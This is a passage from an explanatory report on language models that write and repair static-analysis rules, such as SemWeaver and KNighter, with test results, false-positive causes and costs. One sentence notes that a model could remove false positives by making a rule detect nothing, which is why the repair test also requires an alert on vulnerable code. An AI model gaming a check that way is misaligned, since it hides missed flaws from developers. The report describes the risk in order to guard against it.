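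Test feedback raised the pass rate among compiled checks from 53% to 73%. A developer who has only a description would have no tests, so 53% is probably a better guide there. Of the checks that compiled but never passed, 87% missed code they should have flagged. False positives may be more common than measured, because the tests included only some examples of correct code.

### Testing a rule on vulnerable and fixed code

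A security fix provides a simple test for a new rule. The code has the flaw before the fix and should not have it afterwards, so there are four possible results:

| Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alert | no alert | the rule distinguishes the two versions |
| alert | alert | the rule is too broad, or the alert is about something else |
| no alert | no alert | the rule misses the flaw |
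| no alert | alert | the rule has misunderstood the fix |

KNighter, a system from 2025, has a model read fixes to the Linux kernel and write rules for the Clang Static Analyzer, which checks C code. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, introduced SemWeaver to repair such rules when they fail this test. One of the rules came from a flaw in a display driver, shown here in simplified form:

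```c
/* links has places 0 to N - 1 */
for (i = 0; i < N; i++) {          /* the fix: i < N - 1 */
    primary = links[i];
    secondary = links[i + 1];
}
```

In the last iteration, `i + 1` equals N, which is just past the end of the array. KNighter's rule checked for an `if` statement protecting the access but ignored the loop's limit, so it flagged both versions.

SemWeaver's rule calculates the largest index the loop can read. If the loop runs while `i < B`, that index is (B − 1) + 1 = B, so the access is safe only if B is less than N. The rule therefore flags the vulnerable version, where B = N, but not the fixed version, where B = N − 1.

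To help with such repairs, SemWeaver shows the model part of the analyser's internal view of the code, including the possible orders of execution, the values the analyser is tracking, and the form of the code that the rule receives. In one case, a rule had missed a clean-up function because the analyser represented it as `__free_kfree`. After the model added that name, the rule raised 15 alerts on the vulnerable version and none on the fixed one.

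A new version of a rule must compile and raise an alert on the vulnerable code. If the old version already did both, the new one must also raise fewer alerts on the fixed code. If the rule didn't have to raise an alert on the vulnerable code, the model could remove false positives by making it detect nothing.

Yi and colleagues tested 39 KNighter rules, none of which could distinguish the two versions at the start.

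| Set-up | Rules with an alert on the vulnerable version | Rules with an alert on the fixed version | Rules correct on both | Total alerts on fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 15 | 15 | 0 | 73 |
| KNighter's repair loop | 15 | 13 | 2 | 69 |
| SemWeaver | 23 | 18 | 5 | 123 |
| SemWeaver without the internal view | 21 | 13 | 8 | 68 |

SemWeaver recovered more rules than KNighter's loop, which does not edit a rule that raises no alerts. But F1 was 0.575 with or without the internal view, and more rules were correct on both versions when it was left out. Each set-up repaired some rules that the other did not. Results varied between repeated runs on 12 of the rules, so small differences may be due to chance.

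A rule that passes the test on both versions may still miss the same flaw in other code. SemWeaver also repaired a CodeQL query for a flaw in the image program ImageMagick. In two of three attempts, the new query gave eight results on the vulnerable version and none on the fixed one. But it specified the exact file, function and variable, so it could not find the same mistake anywhere else. The rule with `__free_kfree` also missed all six vulnerable programs in a set of adapted examples.

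Li, Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in KNighter. The rules they generated from 18 fixes found none of 110 other known vulnerabilities of the same general types. A team should therefore also test a new rule on code with different names and structure, then run it on the whole codebase and read a sample of its alerts.

### When a rule is wrong

An analyser applies a mistaken rule everywhere it matches. In the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, CodeQL raised 6,345 alerts about possible null pointers in GPAC, a multimedia program. At least 4,827 were false, all because the functions never return null when used as the project intends, so its developers leave out the null check. People wrote that rule, but a rule written by a model could fail in the same way.

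Wrong labels can do similar damage. In the same study, 3,734 of 5,896 false positives came from misclassifying a point in the program, for example by treating a harmless operation as a sink. These figures cover conventional analysers as well as systems that use models.

Repetition does make such errors easier to correct. Once someone notices the pattern, changing one rule or label can remove all the false positives it caused. A rule that misses a flaw is harder to notice because it produces no alerts. Most of the Android checks that compiled but failed had this fault.

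### The cost of writing rules once

In the Android Lint study, each working check cost $0.12 to $0.35 in model use. Gemini's best set-up produced 96 working checks for about $20, and these checks need no model when they run. PySEType uses a model in every scan, at an average of $0.23 per project. The number of scans after which writing rules becomes cheaper is roughly:

break-even scans = cost of writing the rules / model cost per scan

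For these figures, that is 20 / 0.23, or about 87 scans. A team that scans after every change could reach this number within weeks. The two systems detect different problems, so the calculation shows only the scale of the costs. It also leaves out reading and testing 96 new rules, which would probably cost much more than $20.

Model review can also cost far more than PySEType. RepoAudit, which uses a model to follow paths through a program, cost up to $1,248 for one project in tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues. But PySEType is much slower than CodeQL. On the set of 80 known vulnerabilities, PySEType took about 25 minutes per project, while CodeQL took 15 seconds.

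A team can reuse IRIS's labels until the project or its libraries change, but the final step still calls the model to judge the paths. A complete rule avoids these calls, but it is worth writing only if the mistake is likely to recur, such as a breach of the team's own conventions or the misuse of a function that developers often get wrong. For a flaw that depends on one unusual piece of code, a single model review is likely to take less work.
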